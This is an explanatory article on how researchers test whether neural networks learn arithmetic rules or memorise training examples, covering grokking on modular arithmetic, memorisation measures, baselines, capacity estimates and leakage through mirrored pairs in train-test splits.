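# Testing whether a neural network has learned a numerical rule or memorised its examples

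## Rules, lookup tables and what lies between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training set is a collection of examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer. During training, a procedure changes the weights in many small steps to bring the network's answers closer to the correct ones. Researchers keep other examples, the test set, out of training and use them to see how well the network handles new inputs. Accuracy is the share of a set's examples that the network answers correctly. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on fewer examples or a new task.

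A network trained on answers from an exact numerical rule can reach 100% accuracy on its training set in more than one way. It may compute the rule, it may have stored the answers, or it may use some other method that happens to give the right results on those inputs. These methods can give different results on inputs outside the training set.

Addition modulo 97 is the standard small case. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and keep the remainder after division by 97, so that 50 + 60 gives 13. Counting (3, 5) and (5, 3) separately, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, and the whole task is a table with that many cells. Its lower left-hand corner looks like this:

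| a + b mod 97 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| a = 94 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 95 | 95 | 96 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 96 | 96 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The network is trained on some of the cells and tested on the others. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, used 1,882 pairs for training and 7,527 for testing. Random guessing would get about 1% of the test pairs right, since there are 97 possible answers.

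### Four accounts of a perfect training score

The intended rule is the one that generated the correct answers, here adding and taking the remainder. Lookup memorisation means storing the answers to particular training inputs in a way that does not help with other inputs. Interpolation predicts the answer to a new input from the answers to similar training inputs. A substitute rule is systematic, like the intended rule, but agrees with it on only some inputs.

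Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts a lookup table with the rule on three entries of the modulo 5 table. A fuller version has room for all four accounts. Suppose the training set holds the 20 pairs of unequal numbers and leaves out the five doubles:

| a + b mod 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 |
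| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

For the missing cell 4 + 4, the intended rule, addition modulo 5, gives 3. A lookup table has no entry for this cell, so its output is arbitrary, say 0. An interpolating network averages the answers in the nearest training cells, (3, 4) and (4, 3), and gives 2. A network might also learn a substitute rule, such as adding the numbers in a problem but counting repeated numbers only once. This rule gets all 20 training pairs right, because each contains two different numbers, but it gives 4 for 4 + 4.

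A different test cell would have revealed less. Around 3 + 3, the four nearest training answers are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and their average is 1, which is correct. Interpolation also depends on which cells count as near. If 0 and 4 are neighbours, as on a clock face, the cells around (4, 4) hold 2, 2, 4 and 4, and their average is 3, which is also correct. One correct answer on a held-out pair (one kept out of training for testing) is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the intended rule.

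A network produces an output even for inputs it has never seen, and under lookup memorisation the training data don't determine that output. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on new ones. Disagreement between repeated runs on new inputs therefore hints at lookup, but agreement is harder to interpret because two runs can share a substitute rule.

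More than one of the four accounts can also be true of the same network. It may compute the intended rule for most pairs and store answers for a few exceptions, or interpolate in one region of the table and follow a rule in another. In *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Chaibub Neto (2018) treated learning and memorisation of images as two separate yes-or-no questions, and found networks that did both.

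In modular addition, only the numbers fed to the rule vary. Other tasks involve a family of rules, such as y = ax + c. Here x is the operand, the number to which the rule is applied, and the coefficients a and c determine which rule it is. For example, a = 3 and c = 5 give 3x + 5, while a = 4 and c = 5 give 4x + 5. A network trained only on 3x + 5 may answer correctly for every new x and still be unable to use another value of a, so new operands and new coefficients need separate tests.

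### What a finite test can show

Any finite list of correct answers fits more than one function. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in 1982 with an operation he called quus, which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit quus as well as addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to tests of language models. They argue that testing a model on unfamiliar inputs only adds cases to a finite record.

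Training can produce something like quus without anyone designing it. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) trained networks with a built-in memory of cyclic counters to add binary numbers. The networks trained on problems of up to 10 symbols gave correct sums at those lengths, but got none of 256 sums of two 100-bit numbers right. In these long sums, their error rate was between 4% and 11% on the lowest four bits, but it rose to between 37% and 49% after the first twenty, where guessing would give 50%. Networks of the same design trained on up to 20 symbols got 99.2 to 100% of the long sums exactly right. A test using only short sums would hardly have distinguished the two groups.

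Training may well favour plus over quus because plus is simpler, but this is an assumption about the network and needs its own evidence. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why. Classical theorems link good performance on new examples to the simplicity of the whole class of functions a learner chooses from. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the single function that training selects, and no theorem yet links this to performance on new examples.

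Knowledge of how a learner works can supply such evidence. He and Wu study learners whose decisions depend only on a fixed, finite set of situations. Such a learner may check whether two symbols match, for instance, but may not use a position number that grows with the input. He and Wu prove that there is a size such that any learner of this kind that is correct on all inputs up to that size is correct on every input its memory can hold. The guarantee depends on this restriction, and a test score alone is not enough to establish that a learner meets it.

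An experimenter can test every entry in a closed table, such as the 9,409 pairs of addition modulo 97. A perfect score would still not show whether the network had learned the rule, because a lookup table with 9,409 entries would score the same. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a digit-by-digit procedure for addition and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. On 100 problems with five-digit numbers, the model got 90 sums right, but only 24 of these came with a correct sequence of states. The faulty states show that the model did not carry out the supplied procedure in its written output, but what it computed internally remains unknown.

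A defensible finding therefore has the form "the network behaves as the rule on this domain" and specifies the operands, coefficients and sizes, and how the experimenter drew the test cases. Zhao describes randomly held-out pairs from the modulo 97 table as missing entries of a finite table. High accuracy on them supports a claim about that table but gives no information about numbers above 96 or remainders modulo 98.

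### The discovery of grokking

Modular arithmetic is common in this research largely because Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used it in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on tables for a dozen operations, most of them modulo 97. The network was small, with about 400,000 weights. Every number appeared as an abstract symbol, so the network could not see digits or size and had to learn from the examples how the symbols relate.

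Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near one million. A rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum is called grokking. Zhao measures the delay as the ratio of the times at which the two curves cross a chosen accuracy threshold, and the ratio here is roughly a thousand. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 steps would have been right to report that the network had not generalised, but wrong to predict that it never would.

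The delay depends on weight decay and the size of the training set. The division run omitted weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, to show how late the improvement can come. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most alternatives. With larger training sets, the training and test accuracy curves rose closer together. Near the smallest workable training set, the delay grew steeply. For the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%.

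For some operations, the networks did not generalise. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed even when trained on 95% of the table, and Power and colleagues concluded that they had effectively just memorised the training set. Training was limited to 100,000 steps, however, so longer training might have changed the result. In another experiment, the researchers assigned false answers to up to 1,000 training equations. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the false answers, with only a modest effect on test accuracy. This suggests that the same set of weights can store exceptions and still produce rule-like behaviour.

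*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) interprets a similar run, modulo 113, as a shift from partly memorising pairs to using an internal procedure that works for any pair. The accuracy curves fit that interpretation but do not prove it, and they can exaggerate how sudden the change is. Zhao points out that the probability a network gives to the right answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 while accuracy stays at zero, as long as one wrong answer has a higher probability.

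Such tasks are practical testbeds. The experimenter knows the rule, can list every correct answer, and can draw training and test pairs from the same table, so a failure on the test pairs cannot come from a change in the kind of problem. The experiments also run quickly on a single graphics processor. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call grokking in modular arithmetic the "fruit fly" experiment for research on how networks generalise.

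### What researchers mean by memorisation

Researchers use this name for at least four measurements. The oldest compares training and test accuracy. Sterkenburg and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the difference between the error rate on the training sample and the probability of error on a fresh example from the same source. A large gap shows that the training score does not carry over to fresh examples, but it does not show why, since a poor substitute rule can leave as large a gap as a lookup table.

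A second approach replaces the correct answers with random ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One of their networks reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. When trained the same way on the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy and scored 85.75% on the test set. The random-label result therefore measures what a network can store, which alone is no evidence that it memorised the real data.

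The influence of a single example is the basis of a third definition. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts a label as memorised if the network predicts it after training with that example and would be unlikely to do so after training without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the corresponding score:

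mem(x) = average accuracy on x after training with x − average accuracy on x after training without x

The averages cover many networks trained on different subsets of the data. Feldman argued that a network may need to memorise rare, atypical cases to reach the best possible test accuracy, so a high score does not always indicate a fault.

Finally, one can count the bits of information about the training set that the weights hold; *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the ceiling for small transformers at about 0.8 bits per weight. Applied to two idealised networks for addition modulo 97, the definitions come out as follows:

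| Measurement | Question it answers | Pure lookup network | Network that computes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between training and test accuracy | Does the training score carry over to new pairs? | About 99 percentage points | None |
| Fitting of random labels | Could this kind of network store arbitrary answers? | Same result for both, if they share a design | Same result for both, if they share a design |
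| Influence of one example | Did the network need this pair in order to answer it? | About 0.99 | About 0 |
| Stored bits | How much do the weights hold about the particular training answers? | Grows with each added pair | Stays level once the rule is in place |

The measurements can give different results on real data. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) assigned a random label to each training image and added an output layer that tried to predict it from the internal features of a normally trained network. The layer can succeed only if those features distinguish individual images. Across the images of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, this measure had a correlation of only 0.08 with the single-example score. Near-duplicates help to explain the difference. If a network has stored two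 almost identical images, removing one from training changes little, so both receive a low single-example score. The same can happen with (12, 90) and (90, 12) in an addition table.

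## Baselines: what a memoriser or an interpolator would score

To interpret a network's test score, the experimenter needs to know what a learner without the intended rule would score on the same test after seeing the same training examples. Researchers call these scores baselines, and for a small arithmetic task most of them take a few minutes to work out. It is best to compute them before looking at the network's score, because it is easy to choose a weak baseline afterwards.

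### Baselines for addition modulo 97

The split from the previous section has 1,882 training pairs and 7,527 test pairs. Random guessing would score 1/97, or 1.03%, on average. With so many test pairs, a guesser would score between about 0.8% and 1.3% in 95% of cases, so even a score of 3% would be a sign that the network had learned something.

A learner that always gives the most frequent training answer does slightly worse than chance here. Each answer occurs exactly 97 times in the full table, so the more often it appears in the training set, the less often it appears in the test set. If the most common answer fills 29 training cells, which is typical for this split, only 68 remain for the test, and the learner scores 0.9%. Answers are less evenly distributed in other tasks. In multiplication modulo 97, the answer 0 occurs 193 times and every other answer 96 times, and the greatest common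 divisor of two random whole numbers is 1 about 61% of the time.

Exact lookup can only guess on pairs outside the training set, so it scores about 1% when all the pairs are distinct. It is still useful because it exposes duplicates in a generated dataset. A lookup that ignores the order of the two numbers would score about 21%, since it can use the stored answer for (12, 90) to answer (90, 12).

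A nearest-neighbour learner copies the answer of the most similar training input. Similarity depends on how the network receives the numbers. If each number is an abstract symbol, as in the experiments of Power and colleagues, the nearest training pairs are those that share one number with the test pair. These pairs never have the right answer. For example, 12 + 90 has a different remainder from 12 + b for every other b in the table. The nearest-neighbour score is therefore 0%, which is below chance.

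Kernel regression, in its simplest form, weights each training pair by its similarity to the test pair and picks the answer with the largest total weight. With abstract symbols it does hardly any better. Every training pair with the correct answer differs from the test pair in both numbers, so it gets the smallest weight, while wrong answers can also get weight from pairs that share a number. The correct answer can have the largest total only if it is also the most frequent answer in the training set, so the score cannot exceed 0.9%. Kernel ridge regression, which also adjusts the weights to fit the training answers, has to be run separately to find its score.

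These low scores depend on the encoding. If a learner receives the numbers as quantities or as positions on a clock face, averaging the answers for nearby inputs often gives the right result, as the modulo 5 example showed. A fair comparison tests each similarity method on both the network's own input format and the most helpful format a sceptic could propose.

The last baseline is a small, simple network trained on the same pairs and tuned as carefully as the main network. If it reaches the same test accuracy, the rule may still be learnable from these examples, but the result is not evidence that the larger network has a special ability.

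### Could the network have stored the table?

People often argue that a network with too few weights to store a table of answers must have learned the rule. For addition modulo 97, an arbitrary answer between 0 and 96 takes log2(97), or about 6.6 bits, so storing all 9,409 answers takes about 62,100 bits. A network that memorises only the answers to the 1,882 training pairs needs about 12,400 bits.

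In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) studied how many bits a transformer can store per weight. They trained transformers on strings of random symbols, which have no pattern to generalise from, and measured how much shorter a compressed copy of the strings became with the trained network's help. They added strings until the total saving stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Their smallest network, with 80,400 weights, held about 339,000 bits, more than five times as many as the modulo 97 table contains.

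Later measurements vary by up to a factor of eight. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method and got 3.95 bits after 256,000 training steps but only 3.04 after 16,000. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained on random strings of zeros and ones, some far more frequent than others, and estimated 0.5 to 1 bit.

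| Measurement | Bits per weight | Weights needed for 62,100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, longest training | 3.95 | 16,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 17,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.785 | 79,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5–1 | 62,000–124,000 |

Differences in training probably explain part of the spread. For example, the experiments that produced the 0.785 figure used strong weight decay, while Tan and colleagues used none in their capacity runs.

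A constant number of bits per weight may be the wrong model. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorise random facts, each made up of two input symbols and one answer, like a table entry. They tuned the training settings for each dataset and showed the network every fact up to 40,000 times. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the less favourable growth in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning. But the number of symbols in their experiments grew with the number of facts, and each symbol added its own weights, so the result may not apply to a table with only 97 numbers.

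A weight stored in 32 bits cannot hold more than 32 bits, so a network needs at least 1,941 such weights to store any possible modulo 97 table. Between that figure and about 124,000 weights, whether a network could store the table depends on which capacity estimate one accepts. The network of Power and colleagues, with about 400,000 weights, had room for the whole table even at 0.5 bits per weight.

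The argument is most convincing when the capacity figure comes from the same kind of network, trained the same way. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* makes that comparison for division modulo a prime. For the prime 113, memorising half the table should take about 55,000 weights, at 0.785 bits per weight. The smallest networks to reach near-perfect training and test accuracy had slightly fewer, which suggests that they had found something more compact than a list of answers. But the 0.785 figure is what training achieved on random answers, and a network might store more under other settings.

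Many of the larger networks in the same study generalised without delay even though they had ample room for the training answers, so spare capacity does not imply memorisation. The researchers attribute this to speed. They timed how long each network took to fit random answers and to generalise on division, and found that the smaller networks generalised sooner than they could have memorised.

Tan and colleagues measured how much information a network stored about its training examples. They fine-tuned a language model on 2,000 three-digit additions by adjusting 2.2 million added weights, and accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%. They then measured how much more training had improved the model's predictions on those 2,000 answers than on 2,000 unseen ones, and subtracted the same difference in control runs trained on other sums. About 193 bits were specific to the training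 examples, or roughly a tenth of a bit per sum, although the added weights could store millions of bits.

An experimenter can estimate how much a network can memorise by training the same network, for the same number of steps, on the same inputs with shuffled answers. If it reaches 100% training accuracy, we can't argue that the network is too small to have memorised its examples. If it doesn't, lookup memorisation is unlikely under that training, but interpolation remains possible.

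### Why smooth functions defeat the size argument

Wolfram's page on Enrico Bottazzi, an alumnus of its 2026 summer research programme, lists a project on how neural networks compute cubic polynomials. His network had fewer than 10,000 weights. It took a number x and two coefficients and returned the polynomial's value. A lookup table with steps of 0.001 in each of the three inputs would need a billion cells even if each input covered a range of only 1. Bottazzi concluded that the network must have developed a compressed, abstract understanding of polynomials.

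The count rules out that particular table. A learner that interpolates needs far fewer entries, because a smooth function changes predictably between them. An example is x³ + ax² + bx, with all three inputs between −1 and 1. For any fixed x, the function is linear in a and in b, so two values of each coefficient are enough. Along x the function is curved, and linear interpolation between points a distance h apart has an error of at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative. The second derivative, 6x + 2a, is at most 8 in magnitude, so the error is at most h². With 65 values of x, the spacing is 1/32 and the error stays below 0.001. The whole table has 65 × 2 × 2 = 260 entries. At 16 bits each, they take about 4,200 bits, which would fit in Bottazzi's network even at 0.5 bits per weight.

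This calculation shows that we cannot determine from the network's size whether it interpolates. The same holds for any rule whose answers vary smoothly with the inputs. The size argument is stronger for a rule like division modulo 97, where raising x by 1 changes x/y by an amount that depends on y and can be anything from 1 to 96.

### A rule that similarity gets wrong

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, chose a rule for which predicting from similar examples is bound to give wrong answers. The model predicts a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change in steps. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is the XOR of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by excluding every cell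 where its pattern occurred from the training loss.

Suppose the hidden entry is 111:

| Pattern | Next value | Bits that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 (hidden) | 0 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |

Changing one bit always switches the count between odd and even, so all three nearest neighbours have the opposite answer. Let w(d) be the weight that a voting method gives to a pattern at distance d. The votes for the correct answer minus the votes for the wrong one are 3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3). If the weights never increase with distance, this difference cannot be positive. Even with equal weights, the wrong answer wins by four votes to three. Gray proved similar results for decision trees and for kernel ridge regression with the usual bell-shaped weights, and all these methods scored 0%. A coin toss between the two possible answers would score 50%,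 so 0% indicates systematic error rather than a lack of data.

The proofs cover similarity between the inputs as given. Someone could design a representation that places the hidden pattern among patterns with the same answer, but Gray points out that this would require already knowing the answer.

### How the network recovered the missing entry

The training signal for the hidden entry is indirect and appears only when the network predicts several steps in a row. Suppose the network wrongly gives 0 for a cell with the pattern 111. Training doesn't penalise this error at the first step, but at the second step the wrong value is an input to three cells, the same cell and its two neighbours. Under XOR, one wrong input flips each result, and training penalises these errors wherever the true pattern is a visible one. To remove them, the network has to change its answer for 111.

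Gray used an equation solver to check that this evidence is enough to determine the hidden values. Data from two steps always determined them, with about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns on average, but data from one step never did. The phrase "never seen" in the title therefore means that the network received no direct feedback on the entry, even though the training data determined its value.

The main experiments used two-layer transformers that predicted four steps, under three training regimes. In soft unrolling, the network's predicted probabilities became the input for the next step, so corrections could pass back smoothly through the whole sequence. Hard unrolling first rounded those probabilities to 0 or 1. In the third regime, the network predicted only a single step. Gray compared the regimes on Rule D, which has five input cells and 32 patterns and mixes XOR with other logical operations.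 A run counted as a success if it got at least 70% of the hidden cases right.

| Rule and training | Hidden patterns | Mean accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule D, soft unrolling | 8 of 32 | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, hard unrolling | 8 of 32 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, single step | 8 of 32 | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 150, soft unrolling, 50 epochs | 1 of 8 | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
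| Rule 150, soft unrolling, 220 epochs | 1 of 8 | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |

The single-step result shows why a constant-guess baseline is useful. Always giving the most common answer among the hidden patterns scores 62.5%, so an accuracy of 63.1% is little evidence of partial learning.

The results of 8 in 80 and 47 in 60 are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of patterns. All eight successes at 50 epochs came from two of the eight patterns, and Gray did not run those two again. The other six went from 0 successes in 60 runs to 47 in 60. Four of them then succeeded in every run, and all 13 failures came from the other two, 000 and 111.

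The proof that similarity must fail also covers only Rule 150, whereas the comparison of regimes uses Rule D, which allows some partial interpolation. Soft unrolling is not strictly necessary either. On Rule 30, hard unrolling succeeded in 10 of 60 runs on patterns for which a vote of the three nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

Success also depended on how many patterns were visible. On Rule D, all ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, but none did with 16 hidden. On Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%, presumably because the network's other errors had obscured the indirect signal.

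Gray fitted a polynomial in the three input bits to two networks that had scored perfectly, and recovered XOR. Such a polynomial has eight coefficients, as many as there are input patterns, so it can reproduce any rule on three bits. The fit therefore confirms which function the networks compute but doesn't show how they compute it.

### Operator chains, and a stronger baseline

A second experiment used ordinary training, in which a transformer learns to produce its output one symbol at a time. Each problem combined two operations chosen from seven, such as XOR, AND and shifting the binary digits, on whole numbers from 0 to 63. Applying the first operation to a and b, then the second to the result and c, gives d. The network saw these four numbers and had to name the two operations and apply them to a further number. Gray left one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations out of training each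 time.

The transformer solved 41.8% of the problems with the missing pair, averaged over all 49 choices. Nearest neighbour and a simple network scored 0% on every pair, and kernel ridge regression averaged 4.3%. When Gray removed the intermediate results from the training outputs, accuracy on the four pairs studied in detail fell sharply, from 73.2% to 29.1% in the best case.

Another baseline estimates a table for each operation from the training problems, then tries all 49 pairs to see which fits. On the seven pairs for which Gray lists its score, it got 99.2 to 100%, while the transformer got 11.6 to 73.2%. The training data therefore contained nearly everything needed for a perfect score. The transformer did something the similarity methods could not, but it fell well short of applying the rule reliably. A baseline that uses the structure of the task can reveal this gap, which comparisons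 with weak methods alone would have hidden.

### What an existence proof leaves open

Gray's results include a counterexample that refutes the general claim that transformers can only interpolate. Gray also proves that a single transformer layer can carry out any rule on three neighbouring cells, although training may not find the necessary weights.

The experiments show much less about large language models, as Gray acknowledges. The networks were tiny and the data had no noise. The most successful regime also passed probabilities from step to step, whereas a language model normally learns from text with definite symbols. Text may contain more indirect evidence about rules than the automaton does, but that evidence is also less consistent. A particular model may well compute a particular rule, but finding out requires tests on that model.

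### Seeds, error bounds and checkpoints

Repeated training runs differ by seed, the random choice of starting weights and data order. Gray's 60 longer runs on Rule 150 had a mean accuracy of 71.5% on hidden cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 61.6 to 81.4%. The outcomes were bimodal, with most runs either recovering the entry or failing badly, so the mean does not describe a typical run. An experimenter should therefore report the score of every run and count successes against a threshold chosen in advance.

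Rare failures can also go unnoticed when there are few seeds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* classified 1,736 combinations of network width and prime number by whether every run showed a delay before generalising. Using five seeds instead of ten changed 76 of these classifications. A condition that every run must meet is harder to satisfy with more runs, so any such result should always include the number of seeds.

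A perfect score also has a margin of error. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 correct answers, the error rate could still be 0.3%. The exact formula is better for small n. For example, ten successful seeds out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

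The bound applies only to new cases drawn from the same source as the test cases. If one kind of problem makes up 0.1% of that source, a network could fail on every problem of that kind and still have about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Near-duplicates among the test cases also make the effective number of tests smaller than n.

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint can raise a score without any learning. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, and test accuracy usually fluctuates from one to the next. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the experimenter tests each on its own 500 fresh examples. The scores will have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and the best will be around 55.6%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and are tested on the same examples, but the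 best score is still biased upwards. Picking the best of several seeds has the same effect. Such selection is harmless when the claim is only that some trained network can reach the score, provided fresh examples confirm it, but it biases any claim about typical performance.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using a third set of examples reserved for that purpose. This removes the bias that comes from picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance. In the operator-chain experiment, Gray chose checkpoints on one set and reported accuracy on another, with 500 examples for each pair of operations. If the claim is that a network learned to handle a kind of problem missing from its training without any feedback on it, the set used for choosing should also exclude that kind, because choosing a checkpoint is a form of feedback.

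## Holding out random examples, and how answers leak

The usual first test of a trained network is its accuracy on random examples held out from the table that supplied its training set. The experimenter lists every cell of the table, shuffles the list with a recorded seed, trains on the first part and tests on the rest. The share of the table used for training is called the training fraction. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026), for example, divides the 9,409 pairs of addition modulo 97 into 4,704 for training and 4,705 for testing. A test score well above the 1% expected from a pure lookup table means the network has done more than store individual answers.

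It is best to draw a new split for at least some of the repeated runs. If all runs share one split, their scores vary only because of the seed, and another split might have been harder.

### How much of the table to train on

The outcome depends heavily on the training fraction. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained one small transformer design on tables for 13 primes from 53 to 251, with ten training fractions from 15 to 80% and 50 runs for each combination. They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few directions. This concentration tends to increase when a network generalises. For addition, the change in concentration became sharper as the prime grew and settled around a training fraction of 39%. A finer sweep with primes up to 397 put the boundary at about 42%. Rougher estimates were 43% for multiplication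 and 47% for subtraction.

These boundaries apply to one design trained for at most 40,000 steps. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, all five runs of a wider transformer generalised from 20% of the modulo 97 table, but three needed more than 40,000 steps.

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) measured how long simple fully connected networks take to generalise on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. In the 297 runs that reached 95% test accuracy, doubling the training fraction cut the time to get there by a factor of about 4.1, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. The delay between fitting the training set and generalising ranged from 100 to more than 100,000 steps.

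This relation helps in choosing how long to train. If a network generalises after 20,000 steps with 60% of the table, it will probably need around 80,000 with 30%. A sensible maximum is several times that number, because the fit leaves 27% of the variation in logarithmic time unexplained and excludes the runs that never generalised.

A network that fails to generalise from too few examples may still be able to represent the rule. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks that failed to generalise from a small training set succeeded with the same amount of data when they learned from the outputs of a network that had already generalised. Those outputs carry extra information, so this is not a fair test of learning from the examples alone, but it does show that the networks first failed because they had too little data.

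### Mirrored pairs

A random split puts many pairs, such as (12, 90), in the training set while holding out their mirrors, such as (90, 12). A lookup table that ignores order can then answer the held-out pairs from the training examples it has stored.

Take addition modulo 61 with 33% of the table for training. There are 61 × 61 = 3,721 pairs, of which 1,227 go into training and 2,494 are held out. One pair in 61 is a double, such as (7, 7), and has no separate mirror. For any other held-out pair, the mirror is equally likely to be any of the remaining 3,720 pairs, and 1,227 of those are in training. The expected number of held-out pairs with a mirror in training is

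2,494 × 60/61 × 1,227/3,720 ≈ 809,

or 32% of the test set. A lookup table that ignores order gets all of these right. Lucky guesses on the rest bring its score to between 33 and 34%, without any addition.

The share of leaked test pairs is always close to the training fraction. A larger fraction makes the rule easier to learn, but it therefore also makes the test easier to pass without learning the rule. At Kataria's highest fraction, 97%, a lookup table that ignores the order of the inputs would score about 96% on addition and pass his 95% threshold. But leakage cannot explain his main result, because the training fraction had almost the same effect on division, where x/y and y/x usually differ.

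Mirrored pairs, such as (12, 90) and (90, 12), probably explain a plateau in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. With 20% of the modulo 97 table used for training, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps before rising above 99%. The paper describes 19.9% as near chance, but chance is about 1%. The network began by adding the learned vectors for the two numbers, so it could not distinguish a pair from its mirror. About 19.8% of the test pairs would have had a mirror in training, so a network that had only memorised its examples would have scored about 20%.

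Some networks don't use the leak. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained a network on 80% of the table for modulus 31, using a separate set of weights for each of the two input numbers. About 77% of the held-out pairs would have had a mirror in the training set. Yet at step 4,500, the network already got every training pair right but none of the held-out pairs.

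### Splits without mirrors

The remedy is to treat (a, b) and (b, a) as one unit and put both on the same side of the split. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan compared this with a random split, using a small transformer and modulus 61. They chose the training fractions so that both training sets contained about the same number of distinct pairs when order is ignored. Each column covers ten runs, and the steps are medians:

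| | Random split, 33% | Mirror-free split, 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1,227 | 2,046 |
| Distinct training pairs, ignoring order | 1,021–1,039 | 1,038–1,043 |
| Held-out pairs with a mirror in training | 798–827 | 0 |
| Step at 10% accuracy on pairs without a mirror | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Step at 50% | 3,500 | 4,300 |
| Step at 90% | 5,400 | 7,600 |
| Final accuracy on all held-out pairs | 99.4–99.9% | 99.0–99.7% |

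Under the random split, most runs got 90% of the mirrored pairs right within 520 steps, long before accuracy on the other pairs began to rise. The leak therefore inflated the early scores, but it does not account for the final ones, which were almost as high without mirrors. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the number of distinct pairs, ignoring order, appears to determine when the rise begins. In a single run with a mirror-free split at 33%, which leaves only 622 distinct pairs, the network did not generalise within 15,000 steps.

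Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a transformer on half of the modulo 97 table. It generalised under a random split, but never did in ten runs with mirrors kept on the same side of the split. Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of information in the training set, rather than to the loss of mirrors the model could copy from. They tested this by measuring coverage, the share of unordered pairs that appear in training in at least one order.

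| Split | Coverage | Generalised? |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% for training | 63.7% | Not fully |
| Random, 45% for training | 69.5% | Yes |
| Half for training, 70% of mirrors kept together | 64.8% | Not fully |
| Half for training, 60% of mirrors kept together | 68.0% | Yes |
| Half for training, all mirrors kept together | 50.0% | No |

Both ways of changing the coverage put the boundary between 60% and 70%. The split that failed covered only 50%, so it probably just had too few distinct sums. The boundary depends on the training method. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformer generalised at 55% coverage with weight decay, which Tian and colleagues did not use.

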